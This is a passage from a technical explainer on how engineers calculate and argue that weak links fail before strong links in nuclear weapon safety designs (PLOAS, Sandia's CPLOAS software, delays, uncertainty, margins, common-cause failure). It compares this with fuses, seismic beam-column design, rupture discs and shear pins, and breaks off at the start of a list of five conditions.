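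The PLOAS calculation includes only the links, so it leaves out any energy that reaches the detonators or the explosive by another path. PLOAS is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on the overall chance of a detonation.

### Several links

A modern weapon has two strong links and may have more than one weak link, so analysts must decide which combination of failures counts as a loss of assured safety. *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems* (Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry, 2013) gives four definitions, combining two options for each type of link. Energy can get through either when any one strong link fails or only when all of them have failed. The weapon is disabled either when any one weak link fails or only when all of them have failed.

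If two strong links are in series on the only path to the detonators, energy can pass only when both have failed. If the weapon also needs both weak links intact to work, the failure of either one disables it. Assured safety is then lost only if both strong links fail before either weak link does. This is the most favourable of the four definitions of loss of assured safety. Under the least favourable, safety is lost if any strong link fails before all the weak links have failed. That definition would suit a system in which each strong link blocks a separate path and the weapon can work with either weak link.

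All four definitions fit a single formula. Let $S(\tau)$ be the chance that enough strong links have failed by time $\tau$ to open the way, and $W(\tau)$ the chance that enough weak links have failed by then to disable the weapon. The probability of a loss by time $t$ is

$$\text{PLOAS}(t)=\int_0^t\big[1-W(\tau)\big]\,dS(\tau).$$

For each moment, the integral multiplies the chance that the strong side fails at that moment by the chance that the weak side has not yet failed. If a side fails only when all its links have failed, the analyst multiplies the links' chances of having failed. If one failed link is enough, the analyst multiplies their chances of having survived and subtracts the product from one. Both calculations require the links to fail independently.

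Helton and colleagues warn against the tempting shortcut of calculating this chance as the chance that the strong links have failed by the end of the fire times the chance that the weak links are still intact at that point. The result is too low because it leaves out every case in which the strong links failed first and the weak links failed later, but before the fire ended. In the worked example, the weak link is certain to have failed by 250 minutes, so for any longer fire the shortcut gives exactly zero, when the true figure is 0.037. Even at the most favourable moment, it gives only half that figure.

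### Check values from identical links

PLOAS can be found without an integral if all the links are identical and heat up in the same way. Every order of failure is then equally likely, so PLOAS is the share of orders that count as a loss.

With two strong links (S) and two weak links (W), there are six possible orders of failure: SSWW, SWSW, SWWS, WSSW, WSWS and WWSS. Both strong links fail before either weak link only in SSWW, so the chance under that definition is 1/6. At least one strong link fails before either weak link in the three orders that begin with S, so that chance is 1/2. Both strong links fail before the last weak link in the three orders that end with W, so that chance is also 1/2. Under the least favourable definition, at least one strong link fails before the last weak link. This happens in every order except WWSS, so the chance is 5/6.

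The general formulas for $n_W$ weak links and $n_S$ strong links come from Helton and colleagues. The last column gives the values for a larger system that Groth used to test Sandia's software in *CPLOAS_2 V2.10 Verification Report* (2014).

| Loss occurs if | General value | Two weak, two strong | Three weak, nine strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strong links fail before any weak link | $\dfrac{n_W!\,n_S!}{(n_W+n_S)!}$ | 1/6 | 1/220 |
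| Any strong link fails before any weak link | $\dfrac{n_S}{n_W+n_S}$ | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| All strong links fail before all weak links | $\dfrac{n_W}{n_W+n_S}$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Any strong link fails before all weak links | $1-\dfrac{n_W!\,n_S!}{(n_W+n_S)!}$ | 5/6 | 219/220 |

No designer would build a weapon whose weak links are identical to its strong links, since such weak links would be useless. But the table shows how much PLOAS depends on its definition. With three weak and nine strong links, the same hardware has a PLOAS below half a percent by one definition and above 99 percent by another.

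The spread can be much wider when the links differ. In an example with two links of each kind, Helton and colleagues set the average failure temperatures at 310 °C for the weak links and 560 °C for the strong links, and gave each link its own heating curve. The chance that either strong link failed before both weak links was 0.168. The chance that both strong links failed before either weak link was about 0.0000016, roughly 100,000 times smaller. Both calculations used the same parts and the same fire, so a PLOAS figure means little without its definition.

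### Calculating very small chances

Few realistic cases can be solved by hand. Helton and colleagues show how computers handle them in a second example, which has one weak link and one strong link. Its heating lines are curved to imitate the output of real fire simulations. The failure temperatures follow bell curves, with an average of 310 °C and a standard deviation of 8 °C for the weak link, and an average of 560 °C and a standard deviation of 18 °C for the strong link. The PLOAS is 0.0000151, or about 15 in a million.

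That figure is surprisingly large for parts whose average failure temperatures are 250 degrees apart. The reason is that the strong link heats faster in this example too. If both links heated equally, the chance of the wrong order would be too small to matter. The published curves imply that when the weak link reaches its average failure temperature of 310 °C, the strong link is already at about 475 °C. The strong link is then only 85 degrees below its own average failure temperature, so a very unusual pair of parts can fail in the wrong order.

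One way to evaluate the integral is *quadrature*, which means calculating the height of the curve at many points and adding up the area beneath it. For this example, the simplest version of the method was accurate to four figures with only 65 points. Quadrature can give a wrong answer if the points are too far apart. In the hand-worked example, nine evenly spaced points gave zero because none fell where the curve was above zero.

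The alternative is *Monte Carlo* sampling. The computer draws a random failure temperature for each link, checks which link fails first, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which the strong link fails first is the estimate of PLOAS. This method is easy to program and understand, but it is poor for studying rare events. In the second example, runs of 1,000 and 10,000 draws produced no losses. A run of 100,000 draws produced four, which gives an estimate more than twice the true value, and a run of a million produced 19, which gives an estimate about a quarter too high.

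The zeros were to be expected, because with a true chance of 15 in a million, 10,000 draws will contain no losses about 86 percent of the time. An analyst who stopped there would probably report that the order never reverses. The error of a Monte Carlo estimate also shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many draws.

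*Importance sampling* reduces this problem. The computer deliberately draws more of the unusual parts, such as weak links that fail late and strong links that fail early, and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that the true densities are $f_W$ and $f_S$, and that the computer draws from other densities, $g_W$ and $g_S$, which favour the unusual parts. Each draw in which the strong link fails first then counts not as one loss but as

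$$\frac{f_W(T_W)\,f_S(T_S)}{g_W(T_W)\,g_S(T_S)}$$

of a loss, where $T_W$ and $T_S$ are the two failure temperatures drawn. If the computer draws a certain pair of parts a thousand times too often, each such pair counts for a thousandth. Losses turn up often, and the average still comes out right. In the second example, Helton and colleagues drew the temperatures evenly from a wide range. With 10,000 draws, the number that had shown no losses in plain sampling, they got an estimate of 17 in a million. With 100,000 they were within a tenth of a percent of the true value.

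Importance sampling depends on a sensible choice of which parts to favour. In the hand-worked example, where the wrong order is fairly common, it did little better than plain sampling. It can also do much worse. Groth tried Sandia's two versions on the system of three weak and nine strong links, using the definition that makes a loss almost certain. The true value is 219/220, but one version gave 0.68 and the other 1.03, which is impossible for a probability. Both versions favour early strong-link failures and late weak-link failures, so they waste draws when such failures are already the normal outcome.

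However, no numerical method can correct a badly chosen bell curve. A bell curve never reaches zero, so it allows a tiny chance of absurd failure temperatures, and Helton and colleagues say they have seen this cause serious errors in analyses that supported important decisions. They recommend cutting the curves off at stated limits. In the second example, a new calculation from the published curves shows that cutting both off three standard deviations from their averages would lower the PLOAS from 15 in a million to zero, because no pair of parts could then fail in the wrong order. The original figure therefore comes entirely from parts so unusual that a factory might never have made or tested one.

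### The CPLOAS programs

Sandia has put these methods into a series of programs. Bohn wrote the first, P-RACE. CPLOAS, which Helton and colleagues published with their 2004 report, added the newer formula and more combinations of links. Its replacement, CPLOAS_2, came out in 2012. According to the *CPLOAS_2 User Manual* (Sallaberry and Helton, 2012), the program takes temperatures and pressures calculated by other programs, rather than simulating the fire itself, and combines them with each link's failure properties to calculate the PLOAS.

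Unlike its predecessor, CPLOAS_2 lets the conditions in the fire vary at random as well as the failure points, and it lets a failure point change during the accident, which is useful for a part that weakens as it heats. The user supplies a standard curve for a link's temperature and another for the temperature at which it fails, and the program multiplies each curve by its own random factor. The link fails when its temperature curve meets its failure curve.

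Helton and colleagues demonstrate both features with an imaginary system of 16 compartments in a fire. Three strong links fail when the pressure exceeds a limit that falls as they get hotter. The single weak link fails from heat alone. The chance that any strong link failed before the weak link within 200 minutes was 69 in a million by quadrature. Two forms of plain sampling, with a million draws each, gave 66 and 74 in a million.

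The program includes sampling methods mainly to check the quadrature, which Sandia expects to use for most calculations. As a rule of thumb, Groth says plain sampling becomes inaccurate when PLOAS is below ten divided by the number of draws. With a million draws, the practical maximum for most users, the limit is one in 100,000. Importance sampling lowers the limit to about one in 100 million. Below that, quadrature may be the only method that works, and nothing in the program has been shown to check it reliably. Groth advises that for very small values of PLOAS, the margin in time or temperature between the two failures is more informative to an engineer than the probability.

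The exact values for identical links provide a separate check. For two links of each kind, Helton and colleagues got 0.1662, 0.4998, 0.4991 and 0.8336 by quadrature, against true values of 1/6, 1/2, 1/2 and 5/6. They call such results a strong indication that the program is correct, though not absolute proof. But when all the links are identical, the answer doesn't depend on the fire or on the failure temperatures, so the test would miss an error that shifted every link's failure time equally. Groth therefore also tested systems in which the links differ. Those systems have no exact answers, so she could only compare the program's methods with one another.

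## What can upset the order, and how do engineers show that it holds?

A weak link that fails at a lower temperature than the strong link can still fail second, because heat may reach it late or it may take time to fail once hot. The strong link may also fail from something other than heat. Sandia's analysts have quantified several of these possibilities using hypothetical systems.

### Heat that takes different routes

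The fullest example is the 16-compartment system that Sandia used to demonstrate CPLOAS_2. In *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure Modes* (2013), Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry chose the system's numbers to give interesting results, so it does not describe a real weapon. A fire at 527 °C heats two compartments directly, and the heat spreads to the rest.

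The system has five strong links, and two of these fail from heat, nominally at 350 and 400 °C. It also has two weak links in different compartments. Weak link A nominally fails at 327 °C and weak link B at 277 °C. Each link's temperature and failure point vary at random around the nominal values. The table gives the chance of losing assured safety within 200 minutes under five definitions. (The third figure is new arithmetic from the first two.)

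| Assured safety is lost if | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any of the three pressure-sensitive strong links fails before A | 0.000069 |
| Both heat-sensitive strong links fail before B | 0.0156 |
| Either of the above happens | 0.0157 |
| Both heat-sensitive strong links fail before either A or B | 0.000013 |
| The first or the fourth event happens | 0.000082 |

B has the lowest failure temperature in the system, yet both heat-sensitive strong links fail before it in 1.6 percent of cases. If the failure of A also disables the weapon, that chance falls by a factor of about 1,200. A's failure temperature is 50 degrees higher than B's, but according to the published coefficients, its compartment responds to its neighbour's temperature about forty times faster than B's does. A designer who compared only melting points would probably have wrongly relied on B.

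The heat-sensitive strong links get most of their heat from one of the two directly heated compartments, and B gets most of its heat from the other. A fire on one side only could therefore heat the strong links while B stayed cool for much longer, though Helton and colleagues did not calculate this case.

The other three strong links fail from pressure, which could easily upset the order, because a weak link that fails only from heat offers no protection against a sudden rise in pressure. In the example, the pressure depends on the temperatures of four compartments, so it cannot rise far before the system is hot. This helps to keep the first figure in the table low. The pressure from an explosion next to the weapon would not depend on those temperatures.

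### A delay of one minute

The basic formula assumes that a link fails the moment it reaches its failure temperature, but a real part may take longer. A capacitor, for instance, could reach its melting temperature some time before so much of it has melted that it can no longer hold a charge.

Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf (2007), in *Effect of Delayed Link Failure on Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, tested how much delays in link failure matter by adding delays of a minute or two to the earlier example with two weak and two strong links. In that example, assured safety is lost if both strong links fail before either weak link does.

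| Weak links' delay | Strong links' delay | PLOAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | $1.8\times10^{-12}$ |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | $4.4\times10^{-3}$ |
| 1 minute, shrinking with heat | 2 minutes, shrinking with heat | $6.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| 2 minutes, shrinking with heat | 1 minute, shrinking with heat | $2.1\times10^{-3}$ |

Swapping the two delays changes the answer by a factor of more than two billion. If the weak links are just one minute slower, a design that would otherwise nearly meet the one-in-a-million limit exceeds it by a factor of more than 4,000.

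In the last two rows, the delays shrink steadily from their full length at 10 °C to nothing at 910 °C. At the average failure temperatures, the weak links in the fourth row then gain only about seven seconds on the strong links, and perhaps ten or twenty seconds in the unusual cases that produce losses. That is enough to cut PLOAS by a factor of 24. (The paper's prose attaches the larger and smaller effects of these shrinking delays to the wrong cases, but its tables are clear.)

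A delay acts like a higher failure temperature because the link keeps heating during the delay. The effect depends on the heating rate and on how close together the two links fail. In the previous section's hand-worked example, the weak link warms by two degrees a minute and the failure temperatures are widely spread, so delaying its failure by one minute raises PLOAS only from 0.037 to 0.038. In the 2007 example, losses come only from the extreme ends of two narrow bell curves, so a small shift changes the result greatly.

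Sandia's 2018 report, *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety in Systems with Multiple Time-Dependent Failure Modes*, has the same main title as its 2013 report but deals with delayed failure. Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry published a journal article under the same title in 2022. In both works, a link first degrades into a "precursor condition" and fails some time later. The delay can be constant, vary at random, or depend on the state of the link when the precursor condition begins. To use any of these options, engineers need measurements of how long parts take to fail in a fire, as well as how hot they get.

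### Random variation and lack of knowledge

These calculations involve two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from things that vary at random from one weapon or accident to the next, such as the temperature at which a part fails or the wind during a fire. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from things that have a fixed value nobody knows well, such as the rate at which heat passes through a particular joint. More research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can only describe aleatory uncertainty more accurately.

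In the 16-compartment example, Helton and colleagues separated random variation from lack of knowledge. They treated 40 quantities as poorly known. Of these, 26 described the fire and the flow of heat, and each could lie up to ten percent above or below its nominal value. The other 14 described the random variation, for example how widely a link's failure pressure was spread. The analysts drew 100 combinations of the 40 values, using a method that covers the range of each quantity evenly, and calculated PLOAS for each combination. The resulting probabilities were spread over a wide range, so reporting only one of them would hide how little is known.

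They also tried to identify which of the 40 quantities mattered most, so that engineers would know what to measure next. The usual statistical technique performed poorly because the quantities interact too strongly for it to separate their effects.

Another test removed all the random variation and left only the lack of knowledge. PLOAS then fell to zero in all 100 cases for the pattern in which both heat-sensitive strong links must fail before weak link B. The weak link failed first in every case because the same fire heated all three links, although it failed later in some cases than the strong links did in others. An analyst who mixed weak-link times from one case with strong-link times from another would have found losses that could not happen.

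The random variation came from the heating of the links and from their failure temperatures, and the variation in heating did more harm. This is a problem for designers because they can ask a factory for more uniform parts but can't control how the wind affects heating.

When an analyst knows very little about the unknowns, even a spread of 100 probabilities may overstate that knowledge, because the analyst still had to choose a distribution for each unknown. *Evidence theory* lets the analyst give only a range for an unknown, without saying how likely each value in it is. The result for each event is two numbers. *Belief* is the weight of evidence that guarantees the event, and *plausibility* is the weight of evidence that allows it.

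Suppose that, in the fire of the hand-worked example, the evidence shows that 90 percent of weak links fail between 200 and 450 °C and the rest between 450 and 600 °C. It also shows that 80 percent of strong links fail between 650 and 1,000 °C and the rest between 500 and 650 °C. Nothing is known about how the failure temperatures are distributed within those ranges. The strong link can fail first only in a weapon that has a weak link from the higher range and a strong link from the lower range. If the two are independent, this combination occurs in two percent of weapons, so the plausibility of a loss is 0.02. The belief is zero, because the weak link might fail first even in those weapons. This invented evidence therefore supports only a PLOAS between zero and two percent.

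In 2021, Helton, Brooks and Darby applied the method to a system with one weak link and two strong links in *Evidence Theory Representations for Properties Associated With Weak Link/Strong Link Systems*. They calculated belief and plausibility for the time and temperature at which assured safety is lost. Sandia had earlier warned that the tails of bell curves allow failure temperatures no real part could have. The method helps avoid this because the analyst has to state where each range of possible values ends. The 16-compartment example does so more simply, by using only distributions with definite limits.

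### How much time is left over

PLOAS measures how likely the links are to fail in the wrong order, but not how close they come to doing so otherwise. Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry (2018) therefore derived distributions for three kinds of margin in *Margins Associated with Loss of Assured Safety*. They were working under a mandate from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US stockpile, to quantify margins and uncertainties together.

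The *failure-time margin* is the time at which the strong links fail minus the time at which the weak links fail. It is negative when the strong links fail first, so PLOAS is the probability of a negative margin. In the hand-worked example, the margin is negative in 3.7 percent of cases and can be as low as minus 60 minutes, even though it averages about 160 minutes.

The second margin compares the temperatures at which the two links fail, and it can be misleading. In the same example, suppose the strong link fails at 550 °C and the weak link at 540 °C, a margin of plus ten degrees. The strong link still fails first, because it reaches 550 °C after 214 minutes, while the weak link does not reach 540 °C until 220 minutes.

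The third margin avoids this problem by using only the strong link's temperature. It is the temperature at which the strong link fails minus the strong link's temperature when the weak link fails. In this example, the strong link is at 562 °C when the weak link fails, so the margin is minus 12 degrees, which correctly indicates a loss.

Margins are useful even when PLOAS is zero. Two designs might both have a PLOAS of zero because the weak link always fails before the strong link, by half an hour in one design and by ten seconds in the other. The delay study gives a strong reason to prefer the first.

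### One event, several failures

Weaver describes a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, that includes details of the Goldsboro crash that the official histories leave out. According to Weaver, the aircraft's break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on the bomb that came down by parachute. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", stopped the firing signal.

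If each of four mechanisms had a one in 100 chance of failing in a crash, the chance of all four failing would be one in 100 million, but only if their failures were unrelated. At Goldsboro, a single event defeated three mechanisms. Engineers call the failure of several parts from one event a *common-cause failure*, whether or not the parts fail in the same way.

The present safety case is open to the same error. It combines two subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents to get a failure rate of one in a million for the pair. If just one in a thousand of each subsystem's failures comes from a cause that defeats both, the combined rate doubles to about two in a million. At one percent, it rises to 11 in a million. The one-in-a-million figure therefore holds only if the two subsystems are almost perfectly independent. Donnell requires independence and asks for at least three safety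 subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones.

Designers do want a common cause, such as heat, to reach both a weak link and its strong link. The danger is an event that reaches only one of them, such as a girder that tears the barrier open but misses the weak link.

The PLOAS formulas handle these connections poorly because they treat the links' failures as independent. But in the example from Helton and colleagues, all three pressure-sensitive strong links are exposed to the pressure of one compartment, and both heat-sensitive ones are heated by that same compartment. The calculation still gives every link its own random variation, so one link can get hotter while its neighbour gets cooler. This probably makes the calculated probability of a loss too low when both strong links must fail for a loss to occur.

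They did work out one case with a dependency, the last row of the table of five definitions, in which weak link A serves two subsystems at once and which needed its own formula. The answer was almost exactly the sum of the two separate chances, so sharing the part made no visible difference. This is what one would expect when either event alone counts as a loss, but dependence can increase the risk when safety relies on two things not failing together.

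The order of insults also matters, so Donnell tells designers to assume the worst order. If a fire comes first, it may destroy the weak link before a later crash breaks the barrier. If the crash comes first, it can break the barrier, push the links apart or bury the weak link in debris that shields it from heat, so the fire then acts on parts that are no longer arranged as designed.

Nobody can list all such sequences. In 2008 a maintenance crew entered a missile silo at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming to check a faulty sensor and found that a fire had broken out five days earlier. According to Weaver, the causes included a battery charger that leaked hydrogen, poor ventilation, a shotgun case and a lot of duct tape. The fire destroyed cables leading to the missile but did not damage the warhead.

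Donnell requires designers to demonstrate safety "without precise definition of abnormal environment scenarios", but each PLOAS figure is calculated for one precisely defined fire. Low figures therefore show only that a design passes in the fires someone chose to simulate.

### Why engineers believe the claim

Weaver writes that designers can claim one in a million with no underground nuclear testing and only limited non-nuclear testing, because they build in passive safety features whose behaviour they understand. Donnell says that safety cannot be tested into a weapon, since full accident tests cost too much and the facilities for them do not exist. Even if the facilities existed, he adds, "no number of destructive tests" would be enough, because it is uncertain what accidents may happen.

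Tests of individual parts are more useful, but engineers would have to burn about 3,000 weak links, with none failing too late, to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand would. They need far fewer parts if they measure the temperature at which each one fails. If failure temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 °C, as in Sandia's examples, 20 parts are enough to estimate the average to within about 4 °C.

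Testing 20 parts cannot show how the rarest ones behave. If failure temperatures follow a bell curve, only one weak link in a thousand will fail more than 25 °C above the average. If engineers know only the average and the standard deviation, they have to go 253 °C above the average to be certain that no more than one in a thousand will fail at a higher temperature. For one in a million, the two figures are 38 °C and 8,000 °C. Almost all the confidence engineers can have in a very small probability therefore comes from the shape they assume for the curve.

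The best argument for relying on a material property is that physics limits how much it can vary, even where statistics cannot establish a limit. The melting temperature of a pure material, for example, does not vary by hundreds of degrees between samples. The argument fails if the factory uses the wrong material or assembles the part badly. Such defects fall outside normal variation, so a curve fitted to good parts will not predict them.

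Donnell's manufacturing controls deal with this danger. Designers use a special symbol to mark every feature that is critical to nuclear safety. Changes to a marked feature's design need stricter approval, and the factory checks the feature's materials and processes more closely. To find these features, analysts use *fault trees*, diagrams that trace a dangerous outcome back to the faults that could cause it. They look mainly for single faults and only occasionally for pairs, so they can miss larger combinations like the one at Goldsboro, where the crash defeated three mechanisms at once.

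Aging is a separate problem because it can shift every copy of a part in the same direction. For example, a weak link that fails between 200 and 450 °C will always fail before a strong link that heats up equally fast and fails between 500 and 1,000 °C. If decades in storage raised the weak link's failure temperatures by 100 °C, PLOAS would go from zero to one percent in every weapon of that type. Sandia therefore tests samples from the stockpile throughout a weapon's life. Sampling is good at finding a shift that affects every copy, but it will probably miss a single bad part.

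Reviewers inside and outside the design organisation also examine the architecture, design, documents and production. Their work matters most for independence, because no affordable test can measure it at the one-in-a-million level. Engineers instead have to argue that two subsystems share no weakness, and the strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly they have looked for one. Reviewers with a different background may notice a shared weakness that the designers missed, but they also rely on judgement.

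Engineers can answer Donnell's own objection without testing every accident, by measuring a few material properties and arguing that any dangerous accident must act through them. That argument is persuasive for heat as long as the links warm up together and the weak link fails promptly, but it is much weaker for a crash that rearranges the parts. The figure of one in a million is best read as a design target backed by physical reasoning, because nobody has observed a failure rate that low.

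Older estimates show how unreliable such figures are without that reasoning. Weaver cites an early study that put the chance of an accidental atomic explosion at 100 percent per decade if the weapons were loaded onto aircraft, while the military told the public that such an explosion was essentially impossible. Neither the researchers nor the military knew how the components behaved in a fire.

### The cost of failing too easily

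A weapon whose weak link fails in ordinary use is a dud, and the failure may go unnoticed until the weapon is needed. Weaver calls this the "always/never" problem: a nuclear weapon must always work when its owners want it to and never otherwise. Any part added for safety can also fail and disable the weapon, which is why the Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s. Through the 1970s and 1980s, engineers often waited years or decades for approval and money to make safety improvements they considered urgent.

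A weak link such as the firing capacitor avoids part of this objection, because the weapon needs a capacitor anyway. The drawback is that the capacitor must be made easier to destroy. If one percent of weak links failed early, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would contain about 100 duds, which would be a serious military loss. One percent is thousands of times larger than the chance of a nuclear accident that designers are allowed to accept.

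Adding a second weak link improves safety but produces more duds. In the 16-compartment example, letting either A or B disable the weapon made one kind of loss about 1,200 times less likely. If both links were equally likely to fail early, it would also roughly double the number of duds. More uniform parts help with both problems, because fewer weak links fail at temperatures high enough to threaten safety or low enough to cause duds.

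## How do engineers elsewhere guarantee which part fails first?

Many ordinary machines and buildings contain a part designed to fail before the others. A fuse melts before the cable it protects overheats, and a thin metal disc bursts before the tank it is fitted to.

These parts have an advantage over a nuclear weak link because their failure relieves the part they protect. A melted fuse stops the current through the cable, but a melted weak link does not cool the strong link. The weak link must also stay broken permanently, while a fuse only has to act in time.

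### Fuses and breakers

In a building's wiring, current passes through a main fuse or circuit breaker and then through a smaller one on each branch. If one branch has a fault, its own device should open first, so the rest of the building keeps power. Engineers call this *selective coordination*.

A fuse melts faster at higher currents, so manufacturers publish a *time–current curve* showing how long it takes to open at each current. The curve is really a band, because fuses of the same type vary and because a fuse keeps conducting through an arc briefly after its metal melts. Two fuses are coordinated if the branch fuse's band lies entirely below the main fuse's at every current the supply can deliver, so that even the slowest branch fuse stops the current before the fastest main fuse starts to melt.

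In a large, brief fault, the heat has no time to escape, so melting a fuse takes a roughly fixed amount of $I^2t$, the square of the current multiplied by its duration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the branch fuse always cuts off the current by the time $I^2t$ reaches 5,000 A²s, and that the main fuse needs at least 10,000 A²s to start melting. At 1,000 amperes, the branch fuse cuts off the current within 5 milliseconds, while the main fuse would need at least 10 to start melting. At 2,000 amperes, both times fall to a quarter, so the branch fuse still acts first. The international standard for low-voltage fuses, IEC 60269, simplifies this to a ratio for everyday use. A general-purpose fuse should survive if its current rating is at least 1.6 times that of the next fuse downstream, as with a 160-ampere fuse upstream of a 100-ampere one.

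Circuit breakers are harder to coordinate. Most have an *instantaneous* setting, a current above which they open without deliberate delay. Suppose this is 1,000 amperes for a branch breaker and 5,000 for the main one. A fault of 3,000 amperes opens only the branch breaker, but a fault of 8,000 starts both opening at once, and the whole building may lose power. The branch breaker therefore opens first in moderate faults but may not in the worst ones. Engineers can delay the main breaker, but then the wiring carries the fault current for longer if the branch breaker sticks.

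### Beams before columns

Earthquake engineers expect damage and choose where it will happen. *Seismic Design of Reinforced Concrete Special Moment Frames*, a guide published by NIST, the US standards institute, explains that building codes let engineers design these frames for as little as one-eighth of the force that would arise if the building stayed undamaged. A strong earthquake will therefore probably bend parts of the frame permanently.

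Those parts should be the beams, because a beam supports one floor while a column supports everything above it. If the columns yield, the sway concentrates in one or a few storeys, which may collapse. Yielding beams spread the sway over the height of the building and can still carry their floors. They also limit the load on the columns, because a beam cannot pass on more bending than its own strength allows.

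The American Concrete Institute's code, ACI 318, requires the columns at each joint to have at least 1.2 times the combined bending strength of the beams. Studies cited by NIST found that the ratio must be about four or more for the beams to yield throughout the building while the columns yield only at the base. Columns that strong are usually impractical, so the code allows some columns to yield and requires reinforcement that keeps them from collapsing when they do. STRUCTURE magazine (2019) reported that the 2019 edition adjusted the ratio for joints at roof level, where the columns carry little weight.

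A column-to-beam strength ratio of 1.2 is not enough to guarantee that the beams yield first. Suppose two identical beams meet two identical columns at a joint, and each beam has a strength of 1 and each column a strength of 1.2. When both beams yield, they put a bending load of 2 into the joint. If the columns above and below share it equally, each takes 1 and survives. But the split changes as the building sways, and a column yields once it takes more than 60 percent of the load. Beams can also be stronger than planned. A common high estimate for the strength of steel that has yielded is 1.25 times its specified strength, and beams that strong would make columns of only nominal strength yield even if the columns shared the load equally.

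The code is stricter about *shear* failure, in which a member breaks suddenly across its width. According to NIST, shear failure of columns is the most frequently cited cause of collapse in concrete buildings. To prevent it, engineers use *capacity design*. They decide which places will bend, make a deliberately high estimate of how strong those places could be, and make everything else strong enough to survive the resulting forces. *Detailed Seismic Design of Concrete Buildings*, a text on the European code, notes that engineers size the beams first because the beams determine how strong the columns must be.

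The order can still reverse if someone adds a wall. When a column bends at both ends, the shear force in it is

$$V=\frac{M_{\text{top}}+M_{\text{bottom}}}{h},$$

where the $M$ terms are the bending loads at its ends and $h$ is the height over which it is free to bend. If builders fill the lower half of the space beside the column with masonry, $h$ is halved and the shear force doubles. A column designed to bend slowly may then snap. The NIST guide accordingly tells engineers to detail walls and stairs so that they do not interfere with the frame.

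The 1994 Northridge earthquake in California exposed a related weakness. To save money, engineers had begun designing only some of a building's frames to resist earthquakes, leaving the others to carry weight. Some of those other frames performed badly because the earthquake shook them too. Building codes later became stricter about these frames.

### Discs and pins

A *rupture disc* is a thin sheet of metal that seals an opening in a pressure vessel and bursts before the vessel does. Under the rules of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a single disc's marked burst pressure must not exceed the vessel's maximum working pressure. Except at low pressures, the disc must burst within five percent of its marked value. Manufacturers normally test the vessel at 1.3 times its maximum working pressure. If that maximum is 10 bar, a disc marked 10 bar should burst between 9.5 and 10.5 bar,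 below the 13 bar the vessel held in testing.

But the disc responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides. Engineers often put a relief valve behind the disc to close the opening again after the pressure has fallen. If a pinhole in the disc lets 4 bar build up between the disc and the valve, the disc will not burst until the vessel reaches about 14 bar, which is above its test pressure. A gauge or vent in that space guards against this.

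A rupture disc also can't protect equipment if someone closes the valve between them. At a Goodyear plant in Houston in June 2008, workers closed the valve between a heat exchanger and its rupture disc so that they could replace the disc, and nobody reopened the valve. The next day, steam heated the ammonia trapped in the exchanger. The pressure could not reach the new disc, so it built up until the exchanger burst, killing an employee.

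A relief opening must also be large enough, which depends on engineers correctly judging the worst credible accident. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes a September 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, and the flow was well above the worst case judged credible in an earlier risk analysis. Engineers then had to change the protection.

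*Shear pins* do the same job for rotating machinery. A pin connects a motor's shaft to a blade, and if the blade jams, the pin breaks before the gearbox does. All the turning force passes through the pin, whose strength depends on its material and cross-section. A 6 mm pin is 44 percent stronger than a 5 mm pin of the same steel, and using it instead may make the gearbox fail first. Rust can also make the gearbox fail first if it binds the blade to the shaft, because the pin then carries almost none of the force.

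### What Sandia tried to carry over

Sandia's engineers thought their principles could help other industries. Spray, who had led the division that developed the weak link, wrote *Passive safety concepts applied to critical functions* with Cooper in 1995. It covers nuclear reactors, dams, mass transit and the transport of hazardous materials as well as weapons. They noted that engineers can justify relying on an active system with records of how often its parts have worked, whereas passive safety depends on things *not* working.

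*A thematic approach to system safety* later presented the weapons method as a general process for designing inherently safer systems. *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems* applied isolation, inoperability and incompatibility to a gas furnace's controls, and *System safety based on a coordinated principle-based theme* (1998) worked through an example based on a test rocket launch.

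*Deriving and applying generally applicable safety principles*, a paper from the same 1998 conference as the rocket example, reports that Sandia looked for principles weapon designers had missed and found no others based on physical laws. The search did produce strategies for other industries, but these were mostly parts or combinations of the original three principles. The paper adds that besides principles, a design needs a "safety theme", an overall plan for how its protections work together. A weak link bought as a spare part and added to a finished machine would not be part of such a plan.

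Passive safety was the hardest part to transfer, because a weak link is useful only where disabling the system makes it safe. Brewer points out that a nuclear weapon is used once and is switched off for most of its life, whereas an airliner has to take off, fly and land many times. He counts the airliner's working engines as an active safety feature, since they keep it in the air. A permanently disabled weapon can't be detonated by its firing system, but disabling an airliner in flight would cause an accident. A nuclear reactor also produces heat and needs cooling after it has shut down.

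Sandia National Laboratories' 1999 brochure *What is Surety* acknowledges this difference by ranking systems at four levels of assurance. Commercial air travel is at the second, which relies on skilled people, and reactor cooling systems are at the third, which relies on engineered measures. Only modern nuclear weapons appear at the fourth, where safety rests as far as possible on laws of nature. The brochure says that the same principles can protect power grids and banks, but it mostly proposes computer modelling, warning systems and planning for them, which may be useful but don't make one part fail before another.

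The principles did not spread automatically within Sandia either. In 2008 a rocket motor ignited unexpectedly at its sled track. *Engineered Safety at Sandia* (Schwing, 2012) gives this accident as a reason for introducing a more systematic approach to laboratory safety. Sandia National Laboratories later reported that it used to have a serious injury or major damage about every 18 months, and had had no event with unacceptable consequences since starting a new programme in 2014. That programme treats workers as part of the system and as the main source of error, and a component's melting point does not prevent workers' errors.

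### Five conditions for a guaranteed order

Fuses, beams, discs and pins have little in common as hardware, but they depend on the same five conditions.

1. The parts share a stress. The same current, force or pressure acts on both, or engineers know how the stress on one relates to the stress on the other.
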